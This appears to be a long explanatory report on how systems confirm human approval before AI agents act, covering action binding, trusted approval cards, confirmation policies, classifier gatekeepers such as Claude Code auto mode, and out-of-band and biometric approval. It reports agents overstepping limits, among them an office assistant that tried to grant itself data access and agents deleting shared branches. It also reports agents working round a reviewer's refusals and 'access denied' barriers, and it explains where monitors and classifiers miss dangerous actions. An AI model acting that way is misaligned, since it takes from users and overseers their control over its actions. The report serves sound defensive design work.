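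Two kinds of payment don't fit the basic rule. If nobody knows the final amount when the customer approves a payment, the code must be specific to the maximum the customer agreed to. For a batch of payments, it must be specific to the total and to the specified payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, a batch can be too large for the payer to be made aware of every payee. If a manager approves a payroll of 300 people after seeing only the total, the code can prevent later changes to the list, but she can't use it to check whether everyone on the list should be there.

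### From description to execution

An amount and a payee describe a bank transfer fairly well, but an AI agent may want to send a file, change a database or order equipment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system that binds approvals for actions like these. The agent can act only through a gateway, a program on a separate computer that checks each request. The process has five steps:

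1. **Description.** The gateway writes down the requested action in a fixed format, including every detail the agent supplied to the tool.
2. **Display.** The gateway produces an approval card from that description. The agent may add an explanation, but the card labels it as untrusted.
3. **Digest.** The gateway calculates a digest, or hash, of the description, which changes if even one character does.
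4. **Signature.** The user approves on a phone, where a passkey signs a challenge tied to the digest. The approval also carries a one-time number and an expiry time.
5. **Execution.** The gateway checks the approval, marks it as used and runs the description it stored. It does not accept a new version from the agent.

Without a fixed format, two copies of one order could have different digests, because software can write the same data in several ways, for example with the fields in a different sequence. The gateway would then reject a valid approval. Different actions must also look different on the card. If the card cut off long file names, two files could produce identical cards. Their signatures would still differ, but the user couldn't tell which file she was approving.

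A lecture example from UT Austin shows how much a description may need to include. An agent needs approval to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The description lists the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions. It also includes the preconditions that the student has made no attempts and the quiz is not yet published. If the lecturer approved only "publish the quiz", the agent could choose the student and the times itself. The digest prevents anyone from rewriting the questions after the lecturer approves, which a quiz number alone would not.

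Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the cryptography is not new. They used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that in their design an approval covers only the action signed and works only once. The proof depends on three assumptions, including that the software drawing the card is honest.

The last step protects the user only if the agent has no other way to act. An agent with its own password for the purchasing system could place an order without going through the gateway. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that systems should check authority each time an agent calls a tool, instead of relying on broad access granted at the start. Kodathala and colleagues examined the runtimes that operate agents. In four of the eight runtimes where they could measure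 binding, the action that ran could differ from the one the user had approved.

### A machinery order that changes

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's order for replacement machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address.

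Suppose Helen approves three machines for delivery to Leeds at £18,000 each, a total of £54,000. The new spreadsheet lists five machines for Hull, costing £90,000. If Helen's approval applied to her whole login session, the agent could order all five and the log would record that she had approved them. With binding, the new description has a different digest, so her signature doesn't match and the system must get her approval again, even though the revised spreadsheet may well be correct.

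Expiry and single use deal with cases where the order stays the same. If the supplier's website is slow and the agent submits the order twice, both copies match the digest, but the approval works only once, so the company doesn't end up with six machines. If the order sits in a queue until Friday, it still matches, but the company may have spent the money on something else by then. Tsipursky recommends a short limit, such as five minutes, over a permission that lasts all afternoon. A five-minute limit would not have caught the revised spreadsheet, which arrived after two minutes.

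Single use can also leave an order in doubt if the connection fails just after the gateway submits it, because the gateway may have no record of whether the supplier received it. Submitting the order again could buy the machines twice, but giving up could leave Helen without them. The gateway therefore needs a way to check the order's status with the supplier.

Designers also have to decide which changes require a new approval. Tsipursky would cancel an approval after a material change to the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the user can let a particular detail vary within a limit, much as European payment law allows a maximum amount. Helen could approve any total up to £60,000. A price rise within that limit would need no new approval, but a change of address would.

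An action can also become wrong while its description stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice that someone approves just before the company blocks the vendor. Its proposed system ties the approval to the current state of the company's records, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term *stale consent* for cases where an approved instruction has a different effect by the time it runs. For example, a message to "the project team" will reach an extra person if somebody joins the team after the approval. The paper proposes a dry run to establish the effect before the user approves it.

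Making an approval depend on more of the surrounding circumstances makes it safer but also more likely to be cancelled for no good reason. If any edit to the supplier's record cancelled Helen's approval, she would have to approve the order again after a colleague corrected a phone number. Listing a few preconditions, as in the quiz example, avoids most of these needless cancellations if the designer thinks of the right ones.

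### What the signer sees

Binding guarantees that the system runs what the user signed, but not that the user saw the same thing. A passkey signs a hash of the data it receives and can't recover a supplier and a price from it. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the authenticator doesn't display the challenge it signs, so the user sees whatever the web page shows. Apple's secure intent has the same limitation because it protects only the button press.

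W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation narrows the gap for online purchases. The browser, instead of the shop's page, displays the payment details, and the passkey's signature covers them. The bank then compares the signed details with the payment it expects. Gervais notes that the specification addresses the case of a merchant who gives the bank one amount and the browser another. If a shop tells the browser £40 and the bank £400, the customer sees and signs for £40, so the bank can detect the difference and refuse the payment. The customer still has to trust the browser. The specification is less settled than WebAuthn, since W3C lists it as a Candidate Recommendation Draft.

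In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange. Bybit's wallet required several authorised people to sign each transaction. According to the company, the signers' screens showed a routine transfer between its own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

The signers were the right people, had authority, and signed deliberately. Binding worked in the sense that the network executed exactly what they had signed, but they didn't know what they were signing. Requiring another signature would have made little difference if that signer had relied on the same display.

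Security engineers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the property that the details shown to a signer are the ones she actually approves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, describes how banking devices and hardware wallets try to provide it. A secure chip sends the transaction details straight to a trusted display, bypassing software that an attacker might control. This works well for an amount and an account number, but much less well for a long string of code, which the signer can't interpret even when it is displayed accurately.

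Kodathala and colleagues measured the benefit of a trusted display by having 15 language models act as approvers. When the models read the agent's own description of each action, they caught 30 per cent of the harmful requests. When they read a card produced from the action itself, they caught 98 per cent. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. These results suggest that the card gives a careful reader enough information, but the study included no people, so it can't show whether people would read the card.

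### A card for web browsers

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a trusted display for agents that use a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, trusted software reads the form's destination, recipient, amount and any attached file. It ignores the button's label and the agent's summary, since a hostile web page could have influenced both. The display appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and "deny" is the default. It also warns the user if the recipient or amount was not in their original instruction.

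After the user approves, the software checks the outgoing request against the approved recipient and amount. If either has changed, it cancels the request and shows the confirmation card again.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 13 attack scenarios and 11 scenarios with legitimate tasks. They also tested an ordinary confirmation that took its wording from the web page.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
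|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% |
| Card produced from the action | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary confirmation stopped very few attacks, while the card stopped all of them with almost no effect on legitimate tasks. But the "user" in these tests was a program that denied every request the card marked as high risk. This result therefore shows that the card's warnings and the final check together caught every attack in the set, though a distracted person might have approved some of them despite the warnings.

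The final check also covers less than the card. Irshad and colleagues say in one place that it covers the recipient and amount, and in another that it also covers the type of action and its target. Neither version covers an attached file, so a different attachment could apparently go out under the same approval. Comparing a digest of the whole action would prevent this, but it would also cancel approvals over trivial differences, such as extra spaces, unless the software removed them first.

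### When the action is hard to describe

Weng's design is for coding agents, which run commands on a computer. It aims for what Weng calls consent integrity, which has four conditions:

- Trusted software produces the display from the real action.
- The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as whether the command deletes files or sends data over the network.
- The agent can't alter the display or answer the request itself.
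- No other action can run under the approval.

Weng's prototype compares digests to check that the action about to run is the one the person approved. In three tests, it refused to run an action that differed from the approved one, which Weng describes as a demonstration that the method works as intended. The method depends on every action going through the software that compares the digests. Weng assumes that this happens and that the display is secure, but the prototype implements neither.

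The second condition is much harder to meet. A payment form has a field for the amount, but a command such as "run setup" shows almost nothing about its effects. Weng's software tries to read the script behind the command and marks the action "uninspectable" if it can't work out what the script would do.

Weng tested this on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. The software identified a specific danger in 405 and marked 792 as uninspectable. The other 133, or 10 per cent, would have run without a prompt. The software also marked 87 per cent of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable.

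The "uninspectable" label therefore appeared more often on normal commands than on misuse, about 60 per cent of which carried it (792 ÷ 1,330). A developer who saw the label would learn almost nothing about whether to approve the command. A specific warning is more informative. It appeared on about 30 per cent of the misuse and at most 9 per cent of the normal commands, since the software prompted for 96 per cent of the normal commands in total.

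Weng could reduce the prompts by adding programs to the software's trusted list, but every command that slipped through in the first test used a program already on that list. Some actions may be too obscure to explain on a card. For these, restricting what the command can reach might be safer, so that the user doesn't have to predict everything it might do.

### Approved work that stops, and rejected work that runs

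A system that blocks every unapproved action could still fail to carry out approved ones. If Helen approves an order for machines and the agent never places it, the factory doesn't get them, although nothing unauthorised has happened. The audit *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) checked whether approved work was completed as well as whether rejected work stopped.

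In one experiment, three AI models each attempted 100 retail tasks, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions took place. Of the 300 approved tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol left four unfinished and Claude Haiku 5.5 left three, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all of its tasks. In one unfinished case, the user had approved two cancellations, but the agent carried out only the first and asked again about the second. In another, the agent found a price difference and asked for a new decision, which was arguably correct, so the seven may not all have been errors.

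The runtimes lost far more work than the models did. In Google's Agent Development Kit, three tasks each required two approvals. When both approvals arrived in one reply, the runtime carried out only one of the two actions, in all three tasks and with every model. Another runtime, CrewAI, saved the user's approval but sometimes failed to restart the approved step after a pause. It skipped 336 of 672 approved actions, and completed all 672 after Deng and colleagues repaired the code. The 672 runs came from 42 tasks repeated under different conditions, so the results don't imply that CrewAI would skip half of the actions users approve in practice.

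A third runtime, Agno, had trouble with changed conditions. In one test, the user approved a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer went ahead in all four runs with each model. In a second test, the user withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, but Agno executed the old transfer before it processed the change. Checking the reserve condition at the moment of execution should prevent the first failure. Preventing the second requires a way to cancel an approval before it expires.

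Deng and colleagues also examined a selection of 100 public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting online services and automating tasks. Of these, 59 allowed a fair comparison between approval and rejection. After a rejection, 55 stopped and four carried out the action anyway. Three of the four didn't check which answer the person had given before sending a reply to a customer, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path recorded the item as "Approved", an error that changing one word fixed.

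All four workflows contained an approval step, so a reviewer who checked only whether the step existed would have passed them. An executor that required a valid signature for the specific action would have blocked all four, because a person who clicks "reject" hasn't signed anything. The tests used intercepted services, so no real customer received a message. Four in 59 is about 7 per cent, but Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret and say their results don't estimate how common the problem is in use.

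Gervais suggests testing an approval system by changing the destination, the file or the permissions after a valid confirmation, and by trying to use an expired approval or use one twice. The system should refuse in each case. The audit's findings are a reason to also test simpler cases, such as clicking "reject" and checking that nothing happens, or approving two actions at once and checking that both are carried out. Testers should check the bank balance or the order book itself, because the CrewAI runs had a correctly saved approval for work that never took place.

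## When should an AI agent stop and ask?

Helen's agent may open forty files and run a dozen searches before it orders her three machines. She would soon stop reading its requests if it asked her to approve every step, but if it never asked, she might not learn about the order until the supplier's invoice arrived. A common starting point for deciding which actions need confirmation is whether anyone could reverse them.

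### What makes an action irreversible

An agent that has emailed the wrong person can delete the message from the "sent" folder, but the recipient still has it. In practice, an action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation at a reasonable cost. There are four common reasons:

- **There is no undo.** The system kept no copy of what the agent deleted or overwrote.
- **The action affected outsiders.** A supplier has already cut the steel for an order, or a colleague has lost six hours of computing because the agent cancelled her job.
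- **The action disclosed something.** Taking down a published file doesn't remove it from the computers of people who downloaded it. A leaked password is easier to deal with, since its owner can change it, though not if a thief has already used it.
- **The action widened permissions.** An agent might change one line in its own settings so that it no longer has to ask. Anyone can change the line back, but whatever the agent does in the meantime goes ahead unchecked.

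OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early web-browsing agent, describes a test run before OpenAI added safeguards. The agent made 13 errors on 100 prompts for tasks such as shopping and managing email. Users could have corrected eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe. They included an email to the wrong person and a medicine reminder set for the wrong date, which takes seconds to correct but has to be corrected before the patient misses a dose.

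The harm a command can do depends on what it acts on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Deleting only the copies on the user's laptop might have been what he wanted. In another incident, an agent attempted a migration, a change to a database's structure, on a live database. On a test database, the same commands would have put only test data at risk.

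A system cannot classify a command by its wording alone. It also needs to know what the command will act on, whether a backup exists, who else relies on the target, and what the user has authorised. An agent can be wrong about any of these. For example, Anthropic describes a type of error in which an agent mistakes a shared resource for one used only in testing.

### Lists that the agent can't change

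The simplest way to decide when to ask is a fixed list, enforced by ordinary software outside the AI model. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft with a component called an action guard. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The guard asks the user before an "always" action, such as uploading a file, and lets a "never" action, such as scrolling, go ahead. Clicking a button is "maybe", because a click can turn a page or buy a plane ticket. For "maybe" actions, the guard asks a language model whether the user needs to approve.

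A list can also take into account where an action happens. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computations on shared machines. By default, an agent may edit files in the scientist's project folders without asking, but must ask before it writes anywhere else in the scientist's home directory, where the files that control its own permissions may be. It must also ask before submitting a computation to the shared machines, even if the scientist has turned off confirmation for routine commands. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar rules for internet access by its coding agent, Codex. The agent can reach expected sites, can't reach forbidden ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

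These rules hold even when the agent is confused or a hostile web page has misled it, but they can use only the facts their author thought to include. For example, a permission to run any Python program lets the agent do almost anything the computer can do. Many Claude Code users had granted such permissions for convenience. Anthropic's auto mode suspends the ones it recognises, but Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete.

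### Training the agent to ask

OpenAI also relies on the agent's own judgement. It trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when the agent must stop for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company sets the policy for high-risk actions, and developers can adapt a further policy to their own products. Because the policy is part of the model's instructions, OpenAI can change it quickly when it finds a problem.

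In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for 92 per cent of the confirmations the policy required. OpenAI wrote that confirmations had reduced the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90 per cent. If the agent asks 92 per cent of the time, users would have to catch about 98 per cent of the mistakes it shows them (0.90 ÷ 0.92) to reduce the risk that much. If they caught one in seven, the risk would fall by only 13 per cent.

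By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting confirmation scores for GPT-5.5 of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for general confirmations. The model's system card doesn't define these scores. If they measure the same thing as Operator's 92 per cent, an agent that asked before every click would score 1.00, because the scores don't count needless questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the agents behaved with and without the policy. The tests used realistic office software, ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, and each task had a safe way to finish.

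| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: all misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra: all misaligned outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra: unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra: data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved the overall error rate for Sol, the older model, but made little difference to Astra. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so most of the improvement between the two came from the model, not its written instructions. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke errors, so the percentages don't predict how often users will encounter them.

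When an agent decides for itself when to ask, one misunderstanding can cause both the wrong action and the failure to ask. If it mistakes a live database for a test database, it has no reason to stop.

Long-running work makes this harder. OpenAI tested "dots", agents that run continuously and handle one task after another. The limits on what they could do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dots had to infer the new limits from business records and context. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6 per cent of runs went moderately beyond the intended scope, for example by carrying information into an unrelated task. This rose to 19.7 per cent with ten tasks in between. None of the runs had severe consequences. In a separate test, the dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where a permission explicitly changed partway through a task. The numbers are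 small, but they suggest that agents follow stated limits more reliably than inferred ones.

### A second model as gatekeeper

A separate classifier can decide instead of the agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic found that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and some turn them off altogether. Auto mode is meant to replace most of them. It handles each action as follows:

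1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the project's version history lets the user review them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
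4. If the filter objects, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task.

After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and returns control to the user. If there is no screen on which to ask the user, the system ends the run.

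The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of tools, such as the text of web pages, because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a search or invented it. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

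The classifier applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. It is supposed to evaluate what an action does, however the agent carries it out. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. This helps with opaque commands like "run setup", as long as the agent wrote the script. By default, the classifier blocks code from outside projects, which it may never have received.

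Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the complete classifier:

| Test | Filter alone | Complete classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff use: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far: let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the needless blocks from about 850 to 40, but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another model would have different rates.

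In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends running auto mode in isolated environments.

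OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex, which works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. When Codex asks to go outside the sandbox, a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies the request, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The sandbox's limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*. Claw Times, a news site, reports that the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of such requests inside OpenAI. That figure doesn't show whether the approvals were right, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100 per cent.

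OpenAI tested the reviewer for dots on artificial examples of forbidden actions. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Anthropic's classifier has the same weakness, which suggests that recognising consent is harder for these systems than recognising danger.

The agent must also accept a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the reviewer's refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by trying a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models were more likely to look for a way round other barriers, such as an "access denied" error. Sol did so in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

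### When a question is worth asking

Whoever decides, a simple calculation can show whether a question to the user is worth the interruption. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- *d* is the chance that the person catches a wrong action when asked.
- *c* is the cost of the interruption.

Without a question, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a question, the person misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong actions, so the expected cost is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) + *c*. Asking is cheaper when

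*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, an interruption costs $0.50 (about a minute of time for someone who earns $30 an hour), and *d* is 0.136, a figure from a study described in a later section. If the possible loss is $10,000, asking saves $1.36 on average (0.001 × $10,000 × 0.136), so the agent should ask. If the loss is $1,000, asking saves only $0.14, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The break-even loss is about $3,700.

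The break-even point depends heavily on how many wrong actions people catch and how often the agent is wrong. If people caught half of the wrong actions, it would drop to $1,000. If five actions in 100 were wrong, about the rate of Operator's more serious errors per prompt, a loss of $74 would justify a question. Showing people clearer information can therefore make more questions worthwhile, and a more reliable agent needs to ask fewer.

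The same calculation explains why a classifier can check far more actions than a person can. If a check costs one cent, including the cost of occasionally blocking an action needlessly, and catches 83 per cent of wrong actions, it pays for itself whenever the possible loss exceeds about $12. The one-cent cost is invented, and the 83 per cent comes from Anthropic's small test. That result can't fairly be compared directly with the 13.6 per cent for people, because the two tests used different material.

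An agent might adjust the threshold to suit the task, so it makes sense to keep the calculation outside the model. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment on accepting changes to code in which ordinary software applied thresholds based on how bad each kind of error was. When wrongly accepting a change was treated as being as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the system accepted 58 to 68 per cent of changes. When it was treated as ten times as bad, every version of the system rejected every change. Vaughan considers this correct, because the reviewers weren't good enough at telling good changes from bad ones to justify the risk. An agent in the same position should refer the decision to somebody with better information.

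The rule leaves out several things that matter, including accountability and consent. A company may want a named manager to decide whether to dismiss an employee, even if the agent's recommendation is always right, because somebody has to answer for the decision. A bank also cannot skip Ruth's consent just because its software is 99.9 per cent sure she would give it.

The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. A firm that counts only its own will ask too rarely about actions that harm outsiders. And *d* isn't constant, since people who receive many requests may check each one less carefully. The downside of asking then includes any mistakes the question causes them to miss later.

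An attacker who knows the agent's threshold for asking can stay below it. For example, if the agent asks only about losses above $3,700, the attacker can take $3,000 at a time.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Designers can also reduce the loss from a wrong action so that the agent needs to ask less often. Common methods include spending caps, delayed execution and recoverable deletion.

A *spending cap* limits how much money an agent can commit. A cap of $2,000 per purchase would put every purchase below the break-even point in the example, but the agent could still make twenty of them, so the cap should also cover the total for a day or a month. It should be part of the payment system, where the agent can't change it. If several agents share a budget, the system has to reserve the money before each order; otherwise two agents could each spend the same remaining $2,000. Like the hourly maximum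 on a pain pump, a cap limits the total without checking whether any individual request is right. It also doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

*Delayed execution* gives the user a cancellation window, a set time to stop an action that the agent has announced. A ten-minute window may be plenty at 11 a.m. but useless at 3 a.m., when the user is probably asleep. The agent must not be able to shorten the window.

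With *recoverable deletion*, the system moves deleted files to a holding area, perhaps for 30 days, so they can be restored. The agent must not be able to empty the holding area or delete the backups, or it could repeat its mistake there. This method suits most routine tidying, but not a customer's request to erase personal data, because the customer may object to any copy being kept.

Relying on the agent to reverse its own errors would be risky. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents had to undo their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone. GPT-5.5 reversed its changes perfectly in 52 per cent of cases and preserved the user's work in 57 per cent. Earlier models did much worse, but a copy saved before the session would be far safer than relying on any of them.

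### When nobody answers

Helen might not answer a request because she is asleep, the notification never reached her, or she wants to ask a colleague first. None of these is consent. If the system treated silence as approval, an attacker could get an order approved by making the request at three in the morning.

A request that needs a confirmation should expire or stay on hold if nobody answers. OpenAI built Operator to pause on certain websites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. Auto mode follows the same principle when it ends a run because there is nobody to ask.

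An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. According to Tenten, a developer site, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with tasks that don't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it may make reasonable assumptions about routine details, but it waits for the user's answer on consequential choices.

A cancellation window, after which an action goes ahead if nobody objects, is consistent with this rule if it is used only for actions the agent already has authority to take. Suppose Helen has given the agent standing permission, or authority in advance, to place orders under £500. The agent could place such an order at once, so an hour's delay only gives her an extra chance to stop it. The log should record that the order ran under her standing permission, not that she approved it. The £54,000 order for three machines is outside that permission, so it should not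 go ahead until she confirms it, however long that takes.

Stopping at the wrong moment can also cause harm. An agent that pauses while moving a company's customer records could leave half in the old system and half in the new one, with staff unable to use either. For work like this, the agent should get any confirmation it needs before it starts.

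## How can a system know that a person, and not the agent, approved?

Suppose Helen's agent stops before placing the £54,000 order and asks her to confirm it, and the system receives a "yes". That answer is evidence that Helen approved the order only if the agent could not have produced it. Even without an attack, an agent might produce a "yes" itself because it misread an old message or tried too hard to finish the task.

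A "yes" in the agent's own chat does not prove that a person approved. The model receives the conversation as text, along with web pages, files and its own earlier output, and it may mistake a line in a supplier's email ("yes, please go ahead") for Helen's reply. Software outside the model can track which words came through Helen's login, but that doesn't help if the agent operates her browser and can type there too. An "approve" button on a screen the agent operates has the same weakness, because the website receives the same click whether Helen or the agent presses it.

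*A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by a product manager who builds such systems, describes an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had told it to. The article recommends that higher-risk confirmations require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check with liveness detection.

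Some approval methods that look safe also fail to show that a person, and not the agent, approved. An agent that uses a browser can use a password saved in it, and an agent that manages an inbox can read a one-time code sent there. The agent can't read a code on Helen's phone until she pastes it into the chat.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that would keep passwords and keys in a separate gateway, so that an agent controlled by an attacker would have none to copy. Its security analysis assumes that human approvals come from a trusted part of the system. The rest of the design depends on that assumption, and someone still has to build that trusted part.

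### Sending the request to another device

The usual solution is out-of-band approval, in which the person approves on a separate device or channel from the one that made the request. A common standard for this, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), predates today's agents. It lets a company's software ask an authorisation server to contact the person directly, without going through a browser. Its intended uses include a bank teller identifying a customer and a shopper approving a payment at a till with a phone.

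IBM, the login company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes a security key called the YubiKey, have combined CIBA with agents. In an example from IBM, an agent wants to transfer $500,000 to "Vendor X". With the details of CIBA filled in, the approval works like this:

1. A policy engine checks the proposed action. Routine actions go ahead, and this one needs approval.
2. The software that runs the agent identifies itself to the authorisation server and sends a request. The request says who should approve, for example by email address, and what the action is.
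3. The server replies at once with a reference number and contacts the approver's own device.
4. The approver reads the details and accepts or refuses. For the riskiest actions, accepting also requires a tap on a YubiKey.
5. If the approver accepts, the server issues an access token, a digital pass for the action. The agent's software can keep asking for the token, wait for a notice to collect it, or have the server deliver it.
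6. The software presents the token to the payment service, which makes the transfer.

An ordinary token covers a broad category, such as "make payments". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, replaces the category with structured details and also works with CIBA. Its example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", with separate fields for the amount, the currency, the payee's name and the account. The server asks the user to consent to these details and attaches them to the token. It must reject a request that contains a field it doesn't recognise, which prevents an agent from adding a term that the approval screen can't display.

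A structured request can still grant more than a hurried reader expects. If one request lists "read" and "write" next to "contacts" and "photos", it covers all four combinations. A user who thought she was letting the software read her contacts and add photos has also let it rewrite her contacts. The token may also remain valid after the action is complete. The standard's example token lasts an hour, so the payment service has to make sure it pays only once.

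CIBA can link the request to the approval with an optional short message that appears on both devices. The customer at the bank counter can see the same code on the teller's screen and on her phone. This suits agents less well, because when Helen's agent asks for approval at night, she isn't looking at its screen and has nothing to compare the code with. Even with both screens in view, people may approve without comparing the codes. For this reason, Gervais notes, NIST's current guideline no longer accepts prompts that ask users to compare two codes and approve.

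CIBA also lets the server decide how to check the person, even if the company requests a particular strength of check. "Approved through CIBA" could therefore mean a fingerprint on a registered phone or just a tap on a notification, so the log needs to record which method was used.

The second device helps only if the agent can't use it. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* lists email, text messages and app notifications among the ways to reach the approver. An agent that sorts Helen's email could open the message and follow the link. Auth0 also claims that even a compromised agent can't carry out sensitive actions without explicit human approval, but that's true only if the agent has no other way to reach the payment service.

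IBM makes a stronger claim for the YubiKey, saying that the tap gives "clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action". But anyone can touch a key, so the tap is weak evidence of who it was unless the key also requires a PIN or a fingerprint. IBM has a product to sell, and its account includes no test of the combined system.

### Products that ask for a face

In September 2026 iProov, a British company that sells face verification, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). It sets rules for holding an action, showing it to a person, collecting proof that the person was present and approved, and checking the proof before the action runs. According to iProov, HAPS addresses the case where an agent stays within its permissions but does something its user never intended, for instance because a hostile web page has misled it. iProov calls the specification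 experimental, and the published code implements only part of it.

HAPS doesn't prescribe the kind of proof. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes it as binding "a provider's assertion of human presence and approval" to an action. The bank or supplier receives only a signed statement from the provider that a check on Helen took place. It must still decide whether it trusts that provider and that kind of check, because being "HAPS-compliant" doesn't establish that either is trustworthy.

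iProov launched its own service in October. When a company's policy software decides that an action needs approval, the service shows the action to a named approver. If she approves, she completes a live face check, and iProov issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action. This is the same kind of binding as in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, with a face check in place of the passkey.

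How well the face check protects against impersonation depends on how well the service detects synthetic video and video that bypasses the camera. The company's chief executive says the face protects the process because agents "will never have faces", but an agent only needs a video of Helen's face that the service will accept, and software can generate one.

Independent laboratories have tested iProov's face check. A certificate from the FIDO Alliance (2024), the industry body behind passkeys, reports that the check accepted none of the imitations presented to it. It wrongly accepted 0.021 per cent of impostors, about 1 in 4,800, and wrongly refused 0.14 per cent of genuine users. NIST asks for 1 in 10,000 or better from biometric logins, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the certificate covers matching people to the photographs in their passports and driving licences.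 Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that the check also passed a European test of resistance to injected video at the "High" level.

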